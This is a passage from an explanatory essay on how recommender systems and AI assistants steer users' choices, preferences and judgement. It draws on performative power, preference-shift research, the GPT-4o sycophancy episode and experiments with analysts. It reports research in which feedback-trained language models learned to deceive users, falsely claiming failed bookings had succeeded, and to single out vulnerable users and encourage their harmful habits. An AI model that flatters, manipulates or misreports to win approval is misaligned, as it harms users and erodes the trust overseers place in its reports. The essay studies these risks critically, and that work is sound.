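- u(t) is the system's recommendation, a list of m numbers that gives a weight to each of the m available items.
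- B is an n × m matrix that describes what the items do. Each column is one lesson, and the numbers in it are what that lesson adds to each skill.

The system chooses u by planning several steps ahead to find the series of recommendations with the lowest total penalty. The penalty rises with the user's distance from the target and with the difficulty or number of the recommendations. As the user's state changes, the system plans again from the new state. The formula that Schaffter and colleagues give penalises the size of x itself. If x measured a learner's skills, the formula would reward her for knowing less, so x has to stand for the gap between her skills and the target. Schaffter and colleagues suggest adding the target as a separate constraint if the learner must reach it.

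An autopilot would carry out all of u at once, but a learner takes one lesson at a time. The system therefore turns its plan into a short list, and the user picks one item. Her pick enters the equation as a(t), a list with a 1 for the item she chose and a 0 for every other item:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B(u(t) ⊙ a(t))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, which leaves only the chosen item. Schaffter and colleagues say that this preserves the user's agency. But the user can choose only from what the system has already selected, because choosing a lesson that the system has given a weight of 0 has no effect (0 × 1 = 0).

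Suppose Owen, now a year into his insurance job, starts an online course. He has 2 points in statistics and 2 in programming, so his state is (2, 2). He has begun to think about teaching again, this time maths, so he wants to reach (8, 4). The course provider earns a fee for each graduate it places with a software company, so its target is (4, 8). Each lesson adds one point to one subject. Owen forgets nothing, so A leaves his state unchanged. Reaching either target takes eight lessons.

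Each round has six lessons: a video, a set of exercises and a project in each subject. The three statistics lessons come first, each with the column (1, 0) in B, and the three programming lessons follow, each with the column (0, 1). In the first round the provider's system recommends only programming, so u = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Owen likes projects and picks the programming project, which is last, so a = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). His state becomes (2, 2) + (0, 1) = (2, 3).

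| | System with Owen's target | System with the provider's target |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with three statistics lessons | 6 | 2 |
| Rounds with three programming lessons | 2 | 6 |
| Options in each round | 3 | 3 |
| Possible series of picks | 6,561 | 6,561 |
| Points gained | 8 | 8 |
| Final state | (8, 4) | (4, 8) |

With three options in each of eight rounds, Owen can go through either course in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways, all of which end in the same place. He chooses each lesson, and his choices may make the course more pleasant, but they give him no control over where it ends.

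Most of the five tests would miss this. Owen gains eight points either way, so he is equally capable by that measure. He would also endorse each pick if asked, because he would be comparing a programming project with a programming video. The difference appears only when he compares the two targets.

In this simple case he would probably notice that he was doing a lot of programming. He would find it harder to notice if every lesson mixed the two subjects, or if he had never decided how much statistics he wanted. As with Marta's January page, he could write down his target first and check his progress against it halfway through. After four lessons, he would be at about (5, 3) if he were progressing steadily towards his own target, but at about (3, 5) under the provider's plan.

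Schaffter and colleagues tested their method only on 80 randomly generated lessons and simulated learners who usually picked the top recommendation. The simulations show that the calculations can run, but not that real people would learn more or feel in charge. The equation works equally well no matter who chooses the target. They describe the target as the skills a student "is expected to acquire", a phrase that doesn't specify who sets the expectation.

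### Counting the outcomes still within reach

One response to Owen's problem is to measure how many different outcomes he can still bring about. Researchers who study artificial agents call this kind of quantity "empowerment" and usually express it in bits. If every choice has a guaranteed result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach in a given number of steps. If chance plays a part, it is the most information that the agent's choices could carry about the outcome, so outcomes due to luck don't count.

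Under the provider's system, Owen can reach only one final state, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If each menu had two programming lessons and one statistics lesson, he would regain control over his final state. He could take anywhere from zero to eight statistics lessons, which gives nine possible final states, from (2, 10) to (10, 2), and log₂ 9 is about 3.2 bits.

But the system with Owen's own target also leads to only one final state, so it scores 0 too. By this measure, a faithful assistant disempowers him as much as the provider does. Counting target-setting as one of his choices fixes this. If Owen can enter any of the nine targets and change it later, he can reach all nine outcomes, even if each menu contains only one subject. A passenger has the same indirect control over a chauffeur.

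Empowerment measures have other weaknesses as a guide to control. They count every outcome equally, so a provider could raise Owen's score by adding forty courses he would never want to take. They also ignore how likely each outcome is. A learner who picked at random from the mixed menus would take about 2.7 statistics lessons out of eight and end up near (4.7, 7.3), close to the provider's target. Owen could still reach (8, 4), but most people who chose without thinking would not.

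### How far a platform can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure what people would actually do. They define a company's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its users' behaviour:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of users and u is one user, though u stood for a recommendation in the previous equation. F is the set of actions open to the company, such as new ranking rules. For each action f, z(u) is what the user does now and z_f(u) is what she would do if the company took that action. dist measures how far apart these are, E averages over chance, and the sum divided by |U| averages over all users. "sup" is the largest average that any action could produce, or the limit the averages approach if none is largest.

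Suppose 100 learners are heading for (8, 4) and the provider could switch them all to its own target. Each would finish with four fewer points in statistics and four more in programming, a distance of 8, so P is at least 8. If half responded by leaving for a rival course that still took them to (8, 4), the switch's average effect would fall to 4.

Hardt and colleagues prove something similar in a simple market model. Competition and outside options reduce performative power, but personalisation increases it because the company can push each user until the service is barely worth using. When two companies offer perfect substitutes, performative power can fall to zero. That result assumes users always go to whichever company treats them better, which people like Ines often can't do.

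Performative power also distinguishes learning, in which a company predicts people's behaviour as it is, from steering, in which it changes their behaviour to make it easier to predict. The extra accuracy a company can gain from steering is at most 4LP, where P is its performative power and L is how sharply its prediction error responds to changes in behaviour. A company with little performative power therefore has little to gain from steering.

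Outsiders can estimate performative power without seeing the company's code or knowing its objective. The effect of any single action gives a lower bound, since the most effective action must move people at least as far. Hardt and colleagues take their first estimate from an earlier analysis of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per appearance, about 21% of the usual rate in the second slot.

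For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) asked 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results, and collected about 57,000 clicks in five months. When the extension swapped Google's first two results, the share of clicks going to the original first result fell from 43% to 24%. When the extension moved that result down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On searches where Google showed shopping boxes, the top result got 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place and had adverts and boxes above it than when it came first without them.

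Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so people weren't clicking only according to settled preferences. Position wasn't the only influence, though, because Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the others did when moved there. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they trusted, so the sample may not be typical, but they note that the European Commission reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. People may look further down a list of jobs than a list of web pages, but the experiment gives Owen a good reason to read past the first internship.

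A large effect isn't necessarily a bad one. An excellent tutor changes what her pupils can do, and a search engine that puts the right page first saves people time. *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses the measure to describe how far a platform could shift traffic by changing the forecasts it publishes. The shift could clear a jam or fill a village with cars. Hardt and colleagues say that power is different from harm, and that showing harm takes further argument. They suggest choosing a distance that reflects what users value.

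For Owen, that means measuring the distance from his own target, (8, 4). He starts 8 points away, 6 in statistics and 2 in programming. If he finishes at (4, 8), he is still 8 points away, 4 short in statistics and 4 over in programming. But if he doesn't mind the extra programming, only the 4 missing statistics points count, and he is halfway there. Someone has to ask him whether he minds.

### Jobs that never appear

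A person can examine the options on her screen, but if a job never appears there, she has nothing to accept, reflect on or reverse, and she may not know that anything influenced her. Job advertising on Facebook is the best-documented case.

The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook in the Netherlands and five other countries. According to the group's *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, it specified only that the advertisements should go to adults who lived in the country being tested or had recently been there, and Facebook's algorithm decided which of those adults saw each one. Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports for CNN that advertisements for mechanics went mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women.

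On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook, had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. Digital Policy Alert's *Institute for Human Rights found Meta guilty of gender-based discrimination* confirms the date and lists the ruling as number 2025-17. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intends it. This matters for software that learns, because the account of manipulation discussed earlier requires intention.

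Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, sets out the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Offering job advertisements on Facebook counts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate in providing it. The Institute held that Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. It also held that Meta must investigate how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and take measures to neutralise them. The presumption is especially useful here because outsiders can show an unequal result long before they can explain how the software produced it.

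The Institute's rulings aren't legally binding, but a French authority has since reached a similar conclusion. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, found indirect sex discrimination on 10 October 2025. The watchdog gave Meta three months to report what it would do about its job advertisements, according to the fuller text on LexisNexis. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

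Global Witness's tests measured who saw the advertisements, not who missed out on a job. A woman who wants to be a mechanic can still search for vacancies, so an empowerment measure might show no loss. But she is less likely to come across an advertisement, which can look like a lack of interest. Suppose Facebook shows a mechanic's job to 900 men and 100 women, and 2% of each group apply. The garage receives applications from 18 men and two women, and its owner may well conclude that women don't want the work, even though the women who saw the advertisement were as likely to apply as the men.

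The other women couldn't discover this from their own screens, however carefully they applied the five tests. Somebody has to compare what different people see. Global Witness did this by buying its own advertisements, but Meta could do it for every job it advertises.

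## Does a system that learns from its users change what they want?

Owen could catch the course provider by checking his progress against his written target, but only while he still wants to teach maths. If eight programming projects leave him wanting to be a programmer, he will cross out the old target himself and adopt the provider's plan as his own.

This kind of preference shift isn't bad in itself, and teachers hope to cause it in their students. But training can reward a system for changing its users whether or not the change benefits them.

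### Two ways to raise a score

Suppose a news site judges its recommender system by how well it predicts what readers will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that the system can improve its score by predicting better, as its developers intended, or equally by making the readers easier to predict. For example, inflammatory stories might drive moderate readers away and leave an audience whose clicks are easy to guess.

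Whether the software learns the unwanted method depends on how it is trained. If it is trained only to predict the next click, its training doesn't account for how today's story affects who comes back tomorrow, so it doesn't learn to choose stories for that effect. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do so "hidden", meaning that it exists but the system doesn't act on it.

The researchers tested how easily a program can learn to make its later predictions easier by changing what it has to predict. In one small artificial problem, a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess in any single round was zero for both. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other varied less in later rounds and so became easier to predict. Programs with ordinary training did not learn to use this effect. The researchers then added a second layer of training,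 which ran several copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Now the programs could learn to guess high, because copies that happened to do so made smaller errors later and were less likely to be replaced.

The same second layer made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further in a simulated news service. Krueger and colleagues built some drift into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how much real readers change, but it does show that changing the training method can increase the drift even if the objective stays the same. A company that runs five versions of an assistant for a month and keeps the one with the best ratings is selecting in much the same way.

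*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a personal assistant that changes what its user wants. Alice has health problems, so she asks the assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, so it soothes them. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

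### Ten rounds of advice

A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose Marta brings her chat assistant one decision a week for ten weeks, such as whether to swap a shift or how to answer a rude colleague. The assistant can coach her by asking what matters to her and setting out the options, or it can give her a verdict. Her approval is the chance that she clicks "thumbs up".

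Coaching earns 0.60 every time. A verdict earns only 0.55 at first, because Marta finds it a little bossy. But each verdict gets her more used to being told what to do and raises her approval of the next one by 0.05, up to 0.90.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching every time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
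| Verdicts every time | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 7.6 |

A system that looks one step ahead coaches, because coaching scores 0.60 and a verdict scores 0.55. Since it never gives a verdict, Marta never gets used to verdicts, so the comparison is the same every week and the system totals 6.0 over ten rounds. A system that plans all ten rounds gives verdicts throughout, accepting a small loss in the first week for later gains, and totals 7.6. The two approaches tie at 1.80 over three rounds, and verdicts score higher over four or more.

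The planning system can make Marta dependent without having that as a goal, as long as it can estimate well how her ratings will change. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and the system can permanently move her from one to the other. A system that maximises her ratings as they come in will make the move if it plans far enough ahead and can earn a higher average reward after the move than it ever could without it. Marta changes in several steps, but the same logic applies, since 0.90 is more than 0.60.

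The rise of 0.05 is the most important of these invented numbers. If each verdict instead annoyed Marta and lowered her approval of the next, both systems would coach. So whether planning ahead is dangerous depends on how people react to verdicts, and we need evidence to find that out.

### Early or late preferences

Marta's standards changed along the way, so 7.6 may not be a better result than 6.0. Carroll and colleagues make this problem explicit by adding a symbol to the usual reward function in machine learning, R(s, a, s′), which gives the value of an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. They write R_θ, where θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects her evaluation, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

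Anyone who wants to add up the rewards must now choose a θ for each round. If H is the number of rounds and t counts them from 0 to H − 1, three natural choices are:

- Preferences of the moment: Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)
- Preferences at the start: Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)
- Preferences at the end: Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

They give different answers for Marta. She values each verdict at 0.55 at the start and at 0.90 after ten verdicts.

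| Whose preferences judge | Ten rounds of coaching | Ten verdicts | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's in each round | 6.0 | 7.6 | Verdicts |
| Marta's at the start | 6.0 | 5.5 | Coaching |
| Marta's at the end | 6.0 | 9.0 | Verdicts |

If the assistant coaches her, she still prefers coaching in week ten, but if it gives her verdicts, she comes to prefer verdicts. Either way she approves of what it did, so her approval at the end can't show which was better for her. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no single course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

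Many people will side with the early Marta, but the same numbers could describe her Spanish lessons. In that version, "coaching" stands for grammar exercises and "verdicts" for conversation practice, which embarrasses her at first and becomes a pleasure after eight weeks. The planning system then looks like a good teacher, and the one that never gets past grammar looks too cautious. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right standard. The two stories differ in facts that the ratings leave out. Marta asked to learn to speak Spanish, and conversation practice leaves her able to do it, but she never asked to become someone who wants to be told what to do.

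### Training language models on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when thumbs-up ratings are its reward. They had a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 talk to users simulated by other language models, and repeatedly retrained it on those users' ratings.

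Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to talk users out of the trip or, because they couldn't see the error, to claim that the booking had gone through. It learned to encourage users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.

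The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. This makes the problem hard to find, because a tester who read 20 conversations at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

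Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

These results support only part of the ten-round story. They show that a model trained on approval can learn to do whatever wins it, including treating different users differently. But the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the model mostly exploited weaknesses that Williams and colleagues had given the simulated users from the start. The smoking case comes closest to showing users' preferences change, because users who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it and then rated the assistant more highly, but Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

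OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

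Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it liked it, and no release check tested specifically for flattery. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode shows that real users' ratings can favour flattery. It provides little evidence on whether users' preferences shift, because OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could learn whether they would tire of the flattery or come to expect it.

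### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest body of evidence on real users comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, which also supplied the earlier test for when a lost skill matters. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had access to data that outsiders can't get and a stake in the results.

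To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations. A small model removed the purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Its ratings fell within one step of a human's in over 95% of test cases, which is a fairly loose standard for a four-step scale.

The ratings covered three kinds of distortion, one for each part of the researchers' definition of disempowerment. Reality distortion concerns false beliefs, and in severe cases the assistant confirms a delusion or invents information. Value judgement distortion concerns right and wrong, as when a user relies on the assistant to tell her whether she is a good person. Action distortion concerns decisions that depend on a person's values, as when she sends her partner messages the assistant wrote. The researchers measured only the potential for distortion, because they could rarely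 tell from a transcript what someone truly values or does next.

Anthropic published a summary of the study with approximate rates for each level:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Rates vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. (Anthropic's summary shows slightly higher figures, including 9.5% for relationships.) The rate was below 1% for software development and for education and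 career. That is reassuring for Marta and Owen, although many of those conversations probably concern homework and job applications rather than what to do with one's life.

Users mostly asked for the responses they got. They asked whether they were in the wrong or told Claude to write a message for them, and they seldom objected to the reply. Reality distortion came mainly from Claude agreeing too readily, and rarely from Claude making things up. The rates also rose with users' distress, attachment to Claude, reliance on it and tendency to treat it as an authority.

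Sharma and colleagues found some signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users regretted something they had done on Claude's advice, such as sending a message it had drafted. A typical comment was "it wasn't me". These percentages are probably underestimates, since people who regret a message may not come back to tell the chatbot.

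The researchers then examined more than 560,000 user-rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The increase coincided roughly with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. More of the later conversations were about sensitive subjects, but this explains only part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more open about their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

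Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of rated conversations, and to a larger share of those with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Approval was below average when users showed signs of regretting an action or judgement, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

That pattern would matter less if developers filtered it out before training. Many developers train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues used a model to help write 360 test conversations in which users invited a distorting answer. They generated 32 answers to each and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Choosing from more answers didn't change the share of distorting ones much, so the preference model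 neither favored such answers, as users apparently do, nor filtered them out.

One test conversation closely resembles Marta's ten rounds. A tired user with a report due, who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, asks the assistant to "just decide for me". In one answer, the assistant orders her to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. In the other, it gives nearly the same advice but asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the orders at 0.838 and the question at −0.139. The researchers concede that their grading sometimes depended on a phrase like "you know best". Telling a hungry person to eat seems to do little harm in a single answer, but a habit of giving such orders is more worrying.

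### What the study leaves open

None of this shows that Claude changed what anyone wanted. Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations and didn't follow people over time, so they couldn't see whether getting one verdict made people welcome the next one more. People who already like firm answers may ask for them, get them and rate them highly, which would produce the same approval without any change in what they want. Pappalardo and colleagues note that observational studies of this kind struggle to establish causes and often need to be combined with other evidence.

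The study also doesn't measure how much harm people suffered. A user who asks Claude to write a difficult message may send it, feel relieved and never regret it. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI. Neither found clear long-term benefits for well-being, but that doesn't show that the conversations did harm.

A 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to showing a change in what people want. Talking to a flattering AI about a real quarrel made people less willing to repair the relationship. But the study shows a changed intention after one conversation, not dependence that grows over ten weeks, so the 0.05 in Marta's example remains a plausible guess.

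### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop the system from planning ahead, as with the one-step system, which coached Marta every week. But some bad influence is rewarded immediately. If Marta's first verdict had earned 0.62, even the one-step system would have given verdicts from the start. Clickbait is an example. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid it, because people who feel cheated eventually click less. A short horizon also rules out good plans, such as getting Marta through the awkward weeks of Spanish conversation.

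The experiments with a second layer of training showed that a short horizon is hard to guarantee. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learning program from one group of users to another, so that it never benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in their small test problems but failed in the simulated news service.

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI took the opposite approach, promising in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people come to regret. It wouldn't help Alice, who ended up satisfied, and in Marta's case a rating taken in week ten would favour verdicts by 0.90 to 0.60.

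Developers could instead penalise the system for changing its users. Suppose the assistant loses 0.25 each time Marta's approval of verdicts rises by 0.05. It would lose 1.75 over seven rises, more than the 1.6 it gains from verdicts, so it would go back to coaching. The same penalty would stop the Spanish app from teaching her to enjoy conversation. Developers would also need to know how Marta would have changed without the assistant, or they would penalise it for changes that came with age. Carroll and colleagues examine a stricter rule, under which a person's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the rule allowed the system only to do nothing.

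Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's reward for changing people and rewarding it for keeping them the same. They think removing the reward is often better because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

A third remedy is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start. This favours coaching, 6.0 to 5.5, and gives the assistant no credit for winning Marta over. But it can hold people to preferences they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who begins talking to a therapy chatbot while he still endorses his unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences would encourage that thinking, even if he would soon have questioned it.

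As a compromise, Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system, under every set of preferences they might come to have. Charlie's therapy might fail that test if his present self disliked it enough. The test can also be too permissive. If Marta would rate deciding alone at 0.50 a week, both coaching and verdicts pass, and the test provides no basis for choosing between them.

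The last remedy is to ask people what they want to want. The lawyer who went to work every day could have told an assistant that she would rather have painted, which it could not have learned from her behaviour. Marta might say that she wants to make up her own mind, even on evenings when she would rate a verdict more highly. Sharma and colleagues similarly propose that assistants check in with users from time to time and remember their values.

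Her answer would still need to be interpreted carefully. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. In their version, an assistant takes him at his word and pushes him into a poet's life, which he hates. The assistant can also influence the answer, particularly if developers reward it for what people say at the check-in, because the check-in then becomes another rating for it to raise.

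A company could measure that influence by giving a random half of its users only coaching for two months, leaving the other half with the usual mixture, and then having someone independent ask both groups how they want to make decisions. Any clear difference would be a shift in preferences that the company had caused. The users would still have to say which group they would rather be in, and each group might well choose its own.

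## Do guided people keep the judgement and skill to overrule the system?

At the insurance company, an AI agent now does most of the calculations for Owen's reports. He reads the results, decides whether he agrees and signs. His manager says he can overrule the agent whenever he likes. That permission is of little use if he doesn't notice when the agent has settled a debatable question, or if he could no longer settle it himself. Experiments on analysts, students, programmers and drivers help show whether people in his position keep those abilities.

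### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a test of that assumption on 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what causes what. The researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells the agent they tested.

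Each analyst spent about an hour with the agent, Claude Code, on data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members an advice service and had to decide whether to extend it to every farm or close it. Its board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. To estimate the gain, the analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of analysts who agreed with their agent on each choice.

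| Choice | One option | The other option | Agreed with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more | 90% |
| How to compare them | Levels of output, adjusted for other differences | Changes over time in farms with and without the service | 82% |
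| Which farms to cover | The whole membership | Only farms enrolled in the service | 81% |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to give way if the data clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip or the instructions.

Because a coin flip decided which option the agent argued for, the analysts' agreement with it can show how much it influenced them. If the agent had argued for whatever it rated best, an analyst might have agreed because she had independently reached the same conclusion. With a coin flip, an analyst who ignored the agent would match it about half the time. On average, the analysts matched it 86% of the time. They therefore picked a given option in about 86% of cases when the agent favoured it and about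 14% when the agent favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points.

Stating a preference before the agent made its case only partly protected analysts from being swayed. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, analysts who had done so switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6% when it agreed.

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Slightly more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced the analysts who gave it more credit, so asking Owen would be a poor way to find out how much he relied on his agent.

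The 15% figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it first seems. An analyst who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for that choice, and she might not credit a human colleague who had suggested it either. She can also make a good argument her own by weighing and accepting it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* similarly argues that following a methodologically sensible argument does not in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

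*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With only 50 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. But an essay in The Transmitter gives other reasons to doubt that knowing a field makes people good at noticing what has influenced them. In one experiment, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the number they rolled affected the sentence. In another, 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the software.

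### From the method to the recommendation

The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the advice service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis the effect was 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent had no effect, a difference at least that large in the expected direction would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. A simpler analysis that didn't adjust for the analysts' characteristics gave a p-value of 0.037. The evidence for a direct effect is therefore suggestive at best.

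By that stage the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for argument. But the agent had already helped to produce the estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the advice service raised crop yields by 5% and farmers' costs by 3%. Yield per hectare would rise by 5%, well above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar of cost would rise by only about 2%. Once an analyst has accepted one of these measures, it largely determines her recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service using only the methodological options the agent had been told to favour. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

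This finding should worry Owen most. He would probably examine a recommendation to raise premiums in flood areas closely, but he might skim a line saying that the agent had counted claims per policy rather than per pound insured, even though that choice could determine whether premiums should rise.

The experiment covered one task, one profession and one model, and the researchers made the agents' leanings stronger than normal so that they could measure the effect. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This is a small weakness, because plans are most convincing when they are fixed before anyone sees the data.

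The agents may also have made the analyses better. Eleven other analysts chose to work without one. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The 11 had less experience on average and had chosen their own group, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the agent. The same tool could still reduce an analyst's mistakes while making her judgement calls for her.

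Both options in each choice were defensible, so nobody in this experiment was talked into a bad one. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested whether AI advisers could do that in an experiment published in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times, and between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. Unlike the analysts, these people had little professional knowledge to draw on.

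### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Sometimes the right way to overrule a confident answer is to say you don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments, with a total of 3,132 people, on whether people still admit they don't know when an AI will answer for them.

Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers wanted the model's advice to be wrong, because if it had been good, the results could not have shown whether people followed it out of good sense or blind deference. They chose details that people seldom write about online, because a language model trained mostly on online text is likely to make up answers about them. The model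 they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the AI. In the second, which used pre-recorded wrong answers to rule out the effect of technical failures, the rates were 44% and 3%.

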